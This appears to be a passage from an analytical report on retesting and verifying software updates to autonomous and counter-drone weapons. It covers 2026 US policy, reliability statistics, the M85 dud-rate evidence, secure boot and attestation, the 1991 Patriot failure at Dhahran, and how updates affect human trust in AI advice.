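An expiry date would also limit this drift. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), a Senate bill, would make each verification valid for three years, whereas the directive has no time limit. At one release every eight weeks, though, a weapon could go through about 20 versions in that time. The bill would also treat a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified, so disputes over what "substantially differs" would become disputes over what is substantially similar.

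The bill would also put most of the 2023 retest rules into law, and would make a whole-weapon test mandatory when changes to the state-transition matrix require one. But its retest rules would cover fewer weapons than the directive's, because they apply only to systems under the bill's general policy, and operator-supervised defensive weapons are exempt from that policy. Those weapons would still have to comply with the directive, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress.

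### The orders of 2026

In NSPM-11, the White House ordered a new edition of the directive, due by 3 September 2026. The new edition must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but does not specify whether any of the retest rules are such barriers.

Tan described the update as pending in July. In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* still treated it as unfinished. No reliable public report of a new edition had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. However, an unannounced edition is possible. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex by the same deadline, and that annex could contain rules that outsiders cannot see.

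NSPM-11 also ordered standard methods for testing and verifying AI systems used in national security. The Pentagon (through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to submit them to two senior officials for review. The methods must cover "sustainment", the military term for keeping a system working after delivery, which would normally include updates. They could give "best-available" a firmer meaning, but the memorandum requires them to be published only "where appropriate" and sets no date.

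Defense Secretary Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September concerns a different check, the weapons safety review, which assesses the hazards a weapon poses to its users and people nearby. This review matters more for counter-drone weapons because many of them probably qualify for the exemption from senior review. The services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk.

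The rest of the memo also favours speed. The announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer says officials should reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions, and grant interim or time-limited approvals if tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. An official who refuses a request to use a counter-drone weapon must record the reasons and send them to a joint task force. The announcement mentions no similar requirement for approvals, so refusing may take more work than approving.

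Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, adds that the task force will store hazard assessments and technical data for all these safety reviews. This could make the reviews better as well as faster, because a service could see which version another had tested and what it had found.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo dated 5 November. The changes Vincent (2026) describes in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* concern which lawyers handle the reviews. The copy no longer mentions a deputy general counsel, and completed legal reviews now go through the task force's legal adviser. Vincent reports no change to the rule on repeat safety reviews but does not quote it, so it is still unclear whether the memo itself includes the disputed word "configuration".

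Public accounts of the memo do not define a material change either. A practical solution would be to run automated tests on every update and hold a full review only if the weapon's behaviour changes. If the test images included the crane lorry, the tests would detect the jump in its score without a full review, and that jump would be good evidence of a material change.

The Pentagon's software instruction regulates how developers write and check an update. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed it on 31 August (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). MeriTalk reports that developers must get human approval for AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, treat all AI-generated code as "unverified input", and review that code for safety implications, logical errors and subtle bugs before adding it to a program.

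Human review is useful but may not catch the re-attack fault, because the fault is a missing check and every line of the new code could be correct. The instruction's code-review rule also covers AI-generated tests, which is sensible because an AI tool that misunderstands the time limit could make the same mistake in both the program and its test. It is less clear whether the rule on AI-generated changes covers a retrained classifier. A developer could argue that it does not, because the classifier's new internal numbers come from training and are not code.

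*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense), also changes what counts as evidence. It requires operational testers to accept validated results from automated tests, as well as data from systems in use, if these are realistic enough. Testers must also plan early and observe development, so that they do not have to start from nothing when a version is finished. These requirements could make frequent retesting practical, provided someone checks whether the simulations match conditions in the field.

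### Faster release or fuller retesting

People who favour faster release point out that the old version has faults too, and every week of delay prolongs its use. Delay can also lead to deaths on the weapon's own side. A counter-drone gun that does not recognise the enemy's newest drone may fail to protect the people around it, even if it complies fully with its restrictions. Hegseth made the general argument in a speech on 30 September, reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it."

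The case for fuller retesting is that an update may put the same fault into every munition at once, whereas a badly trained crew affects only its own battery. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Gallego (2026) also warned that weakening the reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might respond by restricting US bases and overflights. The prospect of such restrictions would give an adversary a reason to cause an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded US weapon. Ordinary accident statistics would understate this risk, because an adversary would look for inputs that make the new version fail.

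A simple calculation helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Counting only false engagements, a delay of w weeks for testing is worthwhile if

w · s < p · c · L,

where s is the number of false engagements the new version would prevent each week, p is the chance that it contains a serious fault, c is the chance that testing finds the fault, and L is the number of false engagements the fault would otherwise cause before someone noticed it.

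Suppose the munitions in service encounter 1,000 forbidden objects a week. The two classifiers in the earlier example made 100 and 80 false engagements per 10,000 such objects, so the new one would prevent two false engagements a week. If p is 5%, c is 80% and L is 100, the right-hand side is 4, and testing is worth a delay of up to two weeks. If L is 1,000 false engagements instead, testing is worth a delay of up to 20 weeks. These numbers are invented, and public sources offer no good estimates for a real weapon. The result depends heavily on L, which is the hardest number to estimate before anyone has seen the fault.

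The two sides should have little disagreement over quick tests. A computer can run a path check on eight states in a fraction of a second, and comparing two classifiers on 10,000 stored images doesn't require a test range. The dispute is about field trials and senior reviews, which can take far longer than the eight weeks between some releases in Ukraine.

A staged release could reduce the conflict further. Officials could use the counter-drone memo's time-limited approvals to send a new version to one base first, which would keep L small while they collected data. But a few weapons at one base will rarely encounter the unusual objects that cause false engagements, so several weeks without an error would be weak evidence that the version is safe to release everywhere.

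## How many tests it takes to trust a new version

If a new version gets through a series of trials without a failure, testers can calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible. Suppose they want to show that the hypothetical munition's failure rate is below p, where a failure is an attack that its restrictions forbid. If the true rate were p, the chance of n clean trials in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose a small chance α, usually 5%, that luck will mislead them, and then run enough trials to satisfy

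(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of one in a thousand and 95% confidence, the answer is 2,995 trials. A hundred clean trials show only that the rate is below about 3%. (A handy approximation for the upper limit at 95% confidence is 3/n.)

Every failure makes the test longer. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, a study of an artillery submunition, list the number of trials needed for 95% confidence:

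| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 157 | 208 | 257 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |

Testers should choose a column before they start. If they plan for 299 trials, see one failure and carry on to 473, they give a bad munition two chances to pass. The chance of accepting one with a true failure rate of 1% then rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

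Weapons that meet the limit can also fail the test. A munition that fails once in 3,000 attacks has a third of the failure rate allowed by a limit of one in a thousand, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. If a new version were released every eight weeks, testers would have to run 54 trials every day to finish before the next one arrived.

### Why trials count for less in war

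The formula assumes that trials are independent, that test conditions match those in service, and that the enemy does not adapt, but these assumptions are all unreliable in war.

Suppose testers collect 3,000 clean trials from 100 flights, with 30 passes per flight over the same field in the same light. If the munition handles one pass correctly, it will probably handle the next one too. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this,

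effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of trials per flight and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth about 770, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. Testers rarely know the correlation. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, shows how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation and still obtain a cautious limit.

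A difference between test conditions and conditions of use can bias the result in either direction. The US General Accounting Office's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) reports that one group of rockets from the 1991 Gulf War had a 23% dud rate in acceptance tests. The Army had cooled those rockets to −25°F before firing them and had not retested them at desert temperatures, so nobody could tell from the 23% how many had failed in Kuwait and Iraq. More trials at −25°F would have measured the dud rate at that temperature more precisely without improving the estimate for the desert.

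An adaptive enemy is the hardest problem because p is an average over the objects the munition happens to encounter. Random trials may never include a paint pattern that fools the classifier, but an enemy who discovers one can use it repeatedly.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Testers can learn more from a given number of cases by running the old and new versions on all of them. In the earlier example, the two classifiers processed the same 10,000 images of forbidden objects. The new one corrected 70 of the old one's errors and added 50. The classifiers agreed on the other 9,880 images, which therefore don't help to show which is better. If the two were equally good, each of the 120 disagreements would be like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

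χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (70 − 50)² / 120 = 3.33,

where b is the number of corrected errors and c is the number of new ones. Two equally good classifiers would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07), which misses the usual 5% standard. An exact coin-toss calculation gives about 8%. So even the improvement in the average is uncertain. For every 10,000 forbidden objects, the 95% range runs from about 41 fewer false engagements to one or two more.

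If testers had given each classifier its own 10,000 images and seen the same totals of 100 and 80 errors, the p-value would have been about 0.13. Pairing helps because it removes the variation from images that are hard for both. Even so, if the true rates are 0.7% for corrected errors and 0.5% for new ones, testers would need about 23,500 paired images for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

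This uncertainty applies only to the net change. The new version did make 50 new errors on those images, and its rate of new errors on similar images is probably between 0.4% and 0.7%.

A stricter method comes from *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), which concerns AI agents that revise themselves and check each revision on a benchmark they have used before. It puts a lower limit on the size of the improvement,

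(2q − 1)d,

where q is a cautious estimate of the share of disagreements that the new version wins, and d is a cautious estimate of how often the versions disagree. At 95% confidence, q for the munition is about 0.48. That is below one half, so the method cannot certify any improvement.

Reusing test images can mislead weapons developers too. If a developer retrains the classifier 20 times and no new version is better than the old one, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly better, assuming the results are independent. The developer may then release that version in good faith. A tester can guard against this by keeping a set of images that the developer has never seen and using it only on the final candidate.

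### How much of the old version's record carries over

Version 1 may have been in service for years, and Bayesian methods let an assessor use that record when version 2 arrives. The assessor starts with a prior, a distribution of belief over possible failure rates, and updates it after each trial. But nobody could justify a complete prior for weapon software.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues helped to develop, requires much less. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the least favourable result from all the priors that fit them. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than ε, which is stricter than the required rate p. The least favourable prior puts θ exactly at ε and everything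 else just above p, where a violation of the requirement is hardest to detect. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Take a required rate of one in 1,000 and a stricter rate ε of one in 10,000.

| Confidence in the stricter rate before testing | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in the required rate |
|---|---|
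| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 85% | 1,344 |

The old version's record can supply some of that starting confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes work from 2020 on systems that replace an older one or move to a new environment, and work from 2021 on more general "improvement arguments". In a simple case, an assessor is 95% sure that version 1 meets the stricter rate and 90% sure that version 2 is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 15%, so the assessor starts with 85% confidence that version 2 meets that rate and needs 1,344 clean trials.

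Clean trials can raise the guaranteed confidence only if the assessor starts with some confidence in a failure rate stricter than the target. If the assessor is 85% sure only that version 2 meets the target of no more than one failure in 1,000 attacks, then ε equals p, the terms cancel, and the guaranteed confidence stays at 85% however many clean trials follow.

Treating version 1's record as if it belonged to version 2 can also be too optimistic, even if version 2 can only be better. Suppose there is a 90% chance that version 1 never fails and a 10% chance that it fails once in 50 attacks. If the same were true of version 2, 500 clean trials would make the assessor more than 99.999% sure that it never fails. But the update may have reduced the failure rate in the bad case from one in 50 to one in 500, which still breaks the requirement and is much harder to detect. The same 500 trials would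 then make the assessor only 96% sure.

The main difficulty is justifying the 90% belief that version 2 is no worse, because the available evidence depends on what changed. For a small code change, engineers can point to the proofs and component contracts that still apply. For a retrained classifier, they can use the paired comparison. If the assessor starts with no preference between the classifiers, the 70–50 split gives about 97% confidence that the new one is no worse on average, but only for objects like those in the stored images. Version 1 never made a second dive, so its record provides no evidence about the re-attack mode.

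Service records can also be ambiguous. After a crash, investigators may not know whether the munition misidentified its target or lost track of its position. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence in the software under every possible explanation and using the lowest result. Two such crashes would require three calculations, because both could be misidentifications, both could be position errors, or there could be one of each.

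A commander may care less about the failure rate than about whether the next thousand attacks will all occur without a failure. At a rate of one failure per thousand attacks, the chance of that is only 37%. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst-case values for this kind of prediction in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. These values make it possible to set a requirement for a whole fleet over a period of service.

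### What simulated trials are worth

A computer can run a million simulated attacks overnight, which makes simulation attractive to anyone who needs 2,995 trials. The Pentagon's test office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. But simulated trials count only as far as the simulation matches the real weapon:

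P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure where the simulation shows none).

A million simulated attacks without a failure limit the failure rate in simulation to about three in a million. To limit the rate at which the simulation misses real failures, testers have to fly real trials and compare each one with its simulation. If 299 real trials match their simulations and none fails, they have shown, with 95% confidence, that the simulation misses a real failure in less than 1% of trials. The limit on the real failure rate is the sum of these two limits, so it is still about 1%, which the 299 real trials would have established without any simulation.

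Engineers could fairly object that this calculation ignores physics. They understand a munition's turning circle well enough to predict it at speeds they have not flown, so a few real turns can validate many simulated ones. The objection is much weaker for a camera image of a dusty lorry. Simulation is also very good at finding faults. If a simulated munition dives in minute 34, the code has a real problem, even if the scenery is crude.

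US rules reflect some of these limits. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) allows simulation to replace live data in operational tests, for instance where a live test would be too large or dangerous. The organisation running the operational test must first accredit the simulation for that use. Its plan must set the acceptable uncertainty at the start, and testers must use live data to measure how far they can trust the simulation's results. They repeatedly predict a result, test it live and refine the model.

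The manual also requires a review of any previously validated simulation before a new use. This matters for updates because a simulation that matched version 1 at 50 metres per second may be inaccurate for version 2 at 70, and may not model the climb after a failed dive. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a companion manual, covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems specifically.

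There appears to be no public measurement of the gap between simulated and real false engagements for any autonomous weapon. Public figures do exist for the gap between test-range and battlefield performance of a much simpler restraint, the self-destruct mechanism.

### The limits in the mines protocol

The United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The protocol has been in force since December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*.

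To prove the 120-day limit directly, a state would need to test 2,995 mines and find all of them inactive after 120 days, which is longer than two eight-week software cycles. Testing the mechanisms separately would take far fewer trials. It takes 29 trials without a failure to show that self-destruction fails less than 10% of the time, and 299 to show that the backup fails less than 1% of the time. Multiplying these limits gives a combined failure rate of less than one in 1,000. Each result has 95% confidence, so the combined claim has at least 90%.

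This shortcut works only if the mechanisms fail independently. If damp ruins both, a mine that fails to destroy itself is also more likely to have a faulty backup, and both mechanisms could fail in far more than one in 1,000 mines.

The protocol does not require any of these tests. Mines must be "designed and constructed" to meet the limits, but the text gives no sample size, confidence level or test conditions. States report to one another on the steps they have taken.

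Earlier self-destructing mines show why that matters, though the evidence is disputed. POGO's *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq* relays figures from US government auditors on the 1991 Gulf War. At the reported dud rate of 0.01%, the roughly 118,000 mines that US forces used should have left about 12 duds, but a clearance contractor reported 1,977 in just one of seven sectors in Kuwait. The Department of Defense does not support these figures and complained of factual inaccuracies in the auditors' draft. The auditors concluded in GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) that the effect of using these mines was unknown.

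### The M85 on the range and in Lebanon

The evidence on the M85 is much better. It is an Israeli bomblet, and one common artillery shell carries 49 of them. Each should explode on impact, and if it doesn't, a burning delay should set it off a few seconds later. Manufacturers and several governments claimed that fewer than 1% would fail, and British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74%.

Norway fired 9,408 of the bomblets at a test range in 2006 and counted 104 duds, or 1.11%. Allowing for chance, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 0.9% and 1.3%, so even this large test could not show whether the bomblet met Norway's limit of 1%. The dud rate was 0.92% with a smaller propellant charge and 1.47% with a larger one, which spins the shell faster and damages more fuzes. Some other countries' guns can use a still larger charge, which Norway could not test with its own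 guns.

King and colleagues then examined places in southern Lebanon that Israel had shelled in 2006. They estimated the number of bomblets from the remains of the shells that carried them.

| Source of the figure | Duds | Bomblets | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian test range, 2006 | 104 | 9,408 | 1.11% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 804 | at least 19 | at most 196 | at least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 805 | 17 | 147 | 11.5% |
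| Lebanon, site CBU 601 Alpha | 6 | 49 | 12.2% |

The Lebanese sample is small and was not random. King and colleagues acknowledge that they chose sites where people had reported duds, so a shell whose bomblets all exploded would not have appeared in the study. This bias is too small to explain the result. If the true dud rate were 1%, about 61% of shells would leave no duds, and the other 39% would have an average dud rate of 2.6%. The three sites together had a rate of 10.7%. They also left out 43 duds from three shells that had opened too low or not at all. Including those would raise the rate at the third site to 25%.

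How a failure is defined matters almost as much as where the test takes place. Some manufacturers counted only "hazardous" duds, those that were fully armed. Nine of Norway's 104 duds were armed, so by that measure the dud rate in the same test was about 0.1%. But when Norwegian researchers put unarmed M85 duds in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling, 19.4% of them exploded.

The range result was so much better partly because Norway fired onto hard gravel, where the impact fuze nearly always worked and the self-destruct mechanism was rarely needed. Only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets tested that mechanism. It detonated 26 of them and failed on the nine armed duds, a failure rate of about a quarter. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 12% to 43%. Even the low end is above the 10% that the mines protocol would allow, though that protocol does not cover bomblets.

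The other 95 duds had never finished arming, and the self-destruct mechanism cannot work until the bomblet is armed. The mechanism also shares a detonator with the impact fuze, so a faulty detonator disables both.

Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release*, published with a new edition of the study, denies that any submunition could achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. The organisation campaigns against cluster munitions, and evidence from three sites cannot prove such a general claim. The evidence does show that this bomblet failed about ten times as often in Lebanon as on the test range.

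For the hypothetical munition, the number of trials in the formula is the number of times the restraint had to act. A flight with a perfect radio link does not test the abort on loss of link, and a flight over an empty desert does not test the rule against attacking lorries. To collect 2,995 trials of the abort, testers would need 2,995 flights if they cut the link on every flight, but about 150,000 if they cut it on one flight in 50.

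## Checking the software on the fielded weapon

Test results apply only to the version tested, so a unit needs to know whether its weapons carry that version. A version number on a screen is weak evidence because it may stay the same when a crew loads new settings, and faulty or tampered software can display any number.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same hash, and the chance that a different file happens to match is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The developer of the hypothetical munition could list the hashes of the code, classifier and settings, along with the hardware model numbers, in a short file called a manifest. The hash of the manifest would then identify the whole combination.

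A hash shows whether two copies are identical, but not how much they differ or whether the difference matters. Lowering the minimum confidence score from 0.90 to 0.50 changes the hash as completely as rewriting the whole program.

A technician who compares hashes also needs a trustworthy copy of the correct one. A digital signature solves this problem:

1. The office that approves the version calculates the hash of its manifest.
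2. It combines the hash with a private key, a secret number, to produce the signature.
3. The munition stores the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them.
4. Before it installs an update, the munition recalculates the hashes and checks the signature.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly these files, but not that the software is safe. Version 2 of the munition, which can dive a second time without checking its clock, would still have a valid signature if the office had missed the fault.

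An old version's signature also stays valid after someone finds a fault in the software, so a careless technician or an attacker could reinstall that version. Designers can prevent this with a hardware counter that only goes up, so that the munition rejects any release numbered lower than the last one.

### Secure boot and attestation

A signature check at installation can't detect a file that someone alters later. Secure boot repeats the check each time the weapon starts:

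1. The processor first runs a small program in permanent memory, which nobody can rewrite.
2. That program checks the signature on the start-up software and runs it only if the signature is valid.
3. The start-up software does the same for the main program.
4. The main program checks the classifier and the settings before it uses them.

If a check fails, the munition should not arm. Secure boot establishes that the weapon started with approved software, but an attacker could later exploit a bug to alter the program in memory. The settings are protected only if the designers include step 4.

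Attestation gives somebody outside the weapon evidence of what it is running. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, sets out the roles in IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. An "attester" produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" appraises it, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. Here, the attester would be the munition, the verifier a maintenance computer and the relying party the officer who decides whether to launch. One common method works as follows:

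1. As the munition starts, a security chip records the hash of each piece of software before it runs. The chip never overwrites its record, but combines each new hash with it:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m),

where R is the record, m is the new hash, H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two numbers are joined end to end.

2. The maintenance computer sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the record and the random number with a private key that never leaves it.
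4. The computer checks the signature and the number, then compares the record with a list of approved versions.

The random number stops a tampered munition from replaying an earlier answer. The list is just as important. A 2026 draft among IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* specifies that a verifier needs trusted "reference values" as well as fresh evidence. The verifier also needs endorsements, which are typically the manufacturer's assurances about the device. An armed force may accept its own supplier's assurances about a chip, but a foreign inspector would have less reason to.

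Attestation shows which software a particular weapon loaded at startup, if the chip is sound and the list is up to date. Public sources do not make clear how many fielded weapons have secure boot or attestation.

### Settings files and mixed fleets

Settings need the same protection as code because they can remove a restriction just as effectively. But they are harder to sign because a planning cell writes a new boundary file for each mission and needs its own key, whereas a developer can sign one program for a whole fleet.

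A signature on the settings file would not catch a planner's mistake. If the planner types 100 km instead of 10 km and signs the file, the munition will accept it as genuine. The developer's signed code could, for example, reject any box wider than 20 km or any confidence threshold below 0.80. Each settings file also needs a mission number and an expiry time, or the munition will still accept yesterday's boundary today.

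Signing each file separately leaves another gap. Suppose the developer chose the 0.90 threshold for version 1's classifier. A munition with version 2's classifier and version 1's threshold file would have a valid signature on each file, even though nobody had tested the two together. A signed manifest prevents this because a single signature covers the whole set of files.

Code and settings can be closely linked in commercial releases. DroneShield, which makes equipment that detects and disrupts drones, released an update in 2026 that classifies drones as friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown, partly by serial number. *DroneShield upgrades counter-drone software*, in Manufacturers' Monthly, reports that the same release expanded the library of radio emitters and added control over disruption power in each frequency band. The sensor applies the classification and passes it to other systems,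 so one wrong serial number on a friendly list could presumably mislead every operator who receives the data.

Fleets tend to contain several software versions at once. Three code releases, four classifiers and five threshold files make 60 possible combinations, and a munition that spent months in storage may still carry a combination that the rest of the fleet has stopped using. A central record lists what headquarters sent out, which may differ from what each unit installed.

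Changes near the front line make the record even less reliable. The US Army worked with an operational unit to adapt its target-recognition software for drones, using soldiers' feedback, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. Defense Daily's *Media Gaggle With Lt. Col. Alex Morse* reports that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force is working with soldiers and the manufacturer to "constantly iterate" an AI-enabled interceptor drone. Neither account suggests that soldiers changed software without permission, but this process produces new versions faster than a distant office can easily list them.

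If a unit makes a local change, attestation will report an unknown hash. A strict verifier would then ground the weapon, which gives the unit a reason to bypass the check. It would probably be better to let units change a few settings within signed limits, under their own key, and send the new hashes to the central record when they next connect.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 Americans and wounding 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery that was supposed to protect the air base there never fired. Unlike the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, this failure did not involve a breakdown in restraints on the use of force. The case is relevant here because the Army had released a software correction nine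 days earlier.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US audit report on the failure, explains the fault. After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and examined only a window around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer converted into fractional numbers only 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact form in binary, so the conversion lost a little precision. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 95 billionths of a second per tick, and 100 hours contain 3.6 million ticks:

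3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.34 s.

The window moved by roughly this error multiplied by the missile's speed.

| Time since the system was switched on | Clock error | Shift in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 hours | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 hours | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 hours | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

After about 20 hours the target was outside the window, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The shifts imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but the report elsewhere gives Mach 5, or about 1,700 metres per second, which would make the shift after 100 hours about 575 metres.

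The Army learned of the problem from Israel, whose commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. US commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift in the window after eight hours. Officials thought running the system that long was atypical, but they corrected the software and released it on 16 February. It arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials attributed the delay to the time needed to arrange transport in wartime.

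A more specific warning might have been enough. On 21 February the project office told users that "very long run times" could shift the window, without saying how long that was. Nobody had used the Israeli data to calculate when tracking would fail, though the calculation was simple. The shift grows in proportion to time, so a shift of 20% after eight hours would reach 50%, the point of failure, after 20 hours. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. An order to restart every eight hours would have kept the shift to 55 metres with the old software.

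A signature check would not have helped, because the battery was running approved software. Attestation could have shown headquarters that the battery still had the old version, but someone would then have had to decide whether that version was still fit for use. The Army modified the Patriot software six times during the conflict, and each installation shut a system down for at least one to two hours, so a commander who expects an attack has a good reason to postpone an update.

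### What a crew can check before launch

Attestation can confirm that a munition has the right files, but the crew also needs to know whether the munition's restraints work. Crews can run several checks on the ground with the warhead disconnected.

| Check | What the crew does | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in test | Runs the munition's self-test | A dead sensor, a weak battery or a damaged file | A setting that is readable but wrong |
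| Dry run | Feeds in simulated targets inside and outside the boundary | A boundary or time limit that differs from the order | Errors in recognising real objects |
| Abort test | Sends the abort command during a simulated dive | A command that the munition does not receive or accept | Too little height left to pull away |
| Loss-of-link test | Switches off the transmitter and times the response | A missing timer, or one set to 5,000 seconds instead of 5 | A jammer's noise that the radio mistakes for a live signal |
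| Status display | Compares the version, boundary and active restraints with the order | The wrong file, or a restraint that a technician left off | An error in the software that feeds the display |

The test points for the dry run need to come from the written order. If the order specifies a 10 km box but the boundary file on the munition has a 100 km box, a test program that takes its points from that file will place its "outside" target beyond the larger box and report success. A target 200 metres outside the ordered boundary would expose the error. Crews should also simulate a target at minute 31 of a 30-minute mission, since a correct boundary does not prove the timer works.

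A check just after start-up can't find a fault that grows with running time. At Dhahran, the window was only 7 metres off after an hour, and restarting the system for a test would have removed the error. Endurance tests, like the one the Army ran after the failure, should be done at a test centre rather than by a crew about to launch.

Other restraints need a real flight. The arming interlock unlocks only after a launch, and a proper test of the self-destruct function destroys the munition. A crew can also do little to check the limit on target class. If a crew shows the camera 20 civilian trucks and the munition rejects them all, this only rules out an error rate above about 14%, even if the trucks are typical.

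The choice of cases matters when the crew sees so few. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this on 280 people recruited online. Each participant corrected a software agent that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls. The researchers then replaced the agent with an updated version, and most participants had to choose between the two. When the update had made the agent worse overall, 42.0% of the people who watched both versions on the familiar grid chose correctly, which is worse than guessing, even though the researchers had warned them that updates could do harm. Among people who saw a grid on which the two versions' scores differed most, 72.7% chose correctly.

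The participants were not soldiers and the task was a simple game. Still, the result suggests that a dry run should focus on cases where the new version behaves differently, such as a second dive after the time limit or the lorry with a folded crane. The developer would have to supply those cases, because a crew rarely has both versions to compare. Crews' satisfaction with a demonstration may be a poor guide to its usefulness, since participants rated the two kinds about equally.

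### How an update can mislead its users

Even an improvement can cause trouble if people have learned when to distrust the old version. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to label objects as defective or not with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also pay for a perfect answer, but then they earned nothing for that object.

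Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice earned, on average,

0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0 cents.

Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. After 75 of 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. In one group, the update introduced no new errors. Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. Those teams did better than teams with no update. In another group, the update made Marvin fail on objects it used to get right, and those teams did worse than if they had kept the less accurate version.

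The payments help explain this. A worker who knew all of Marvin's errors would earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Each unexpected error would lose the worker 16 cents, so one in every 80 objects would cancel that gain. With a milder penalty, the incompatible update might well have helped. Weapons are closer to the case with the harsh penalty, although a crew often has no equivalent of the perfect answer.

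Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

Ordinary prediction models have scored as low as 0.40 after being retrained on more data. The munition's two classifiers in the earlier example score 9,850 / 9,900, or 0.995, even though most of the new classifier's false engagements are new errors. If errors are rare, a list of the new ones is more informative than the score.

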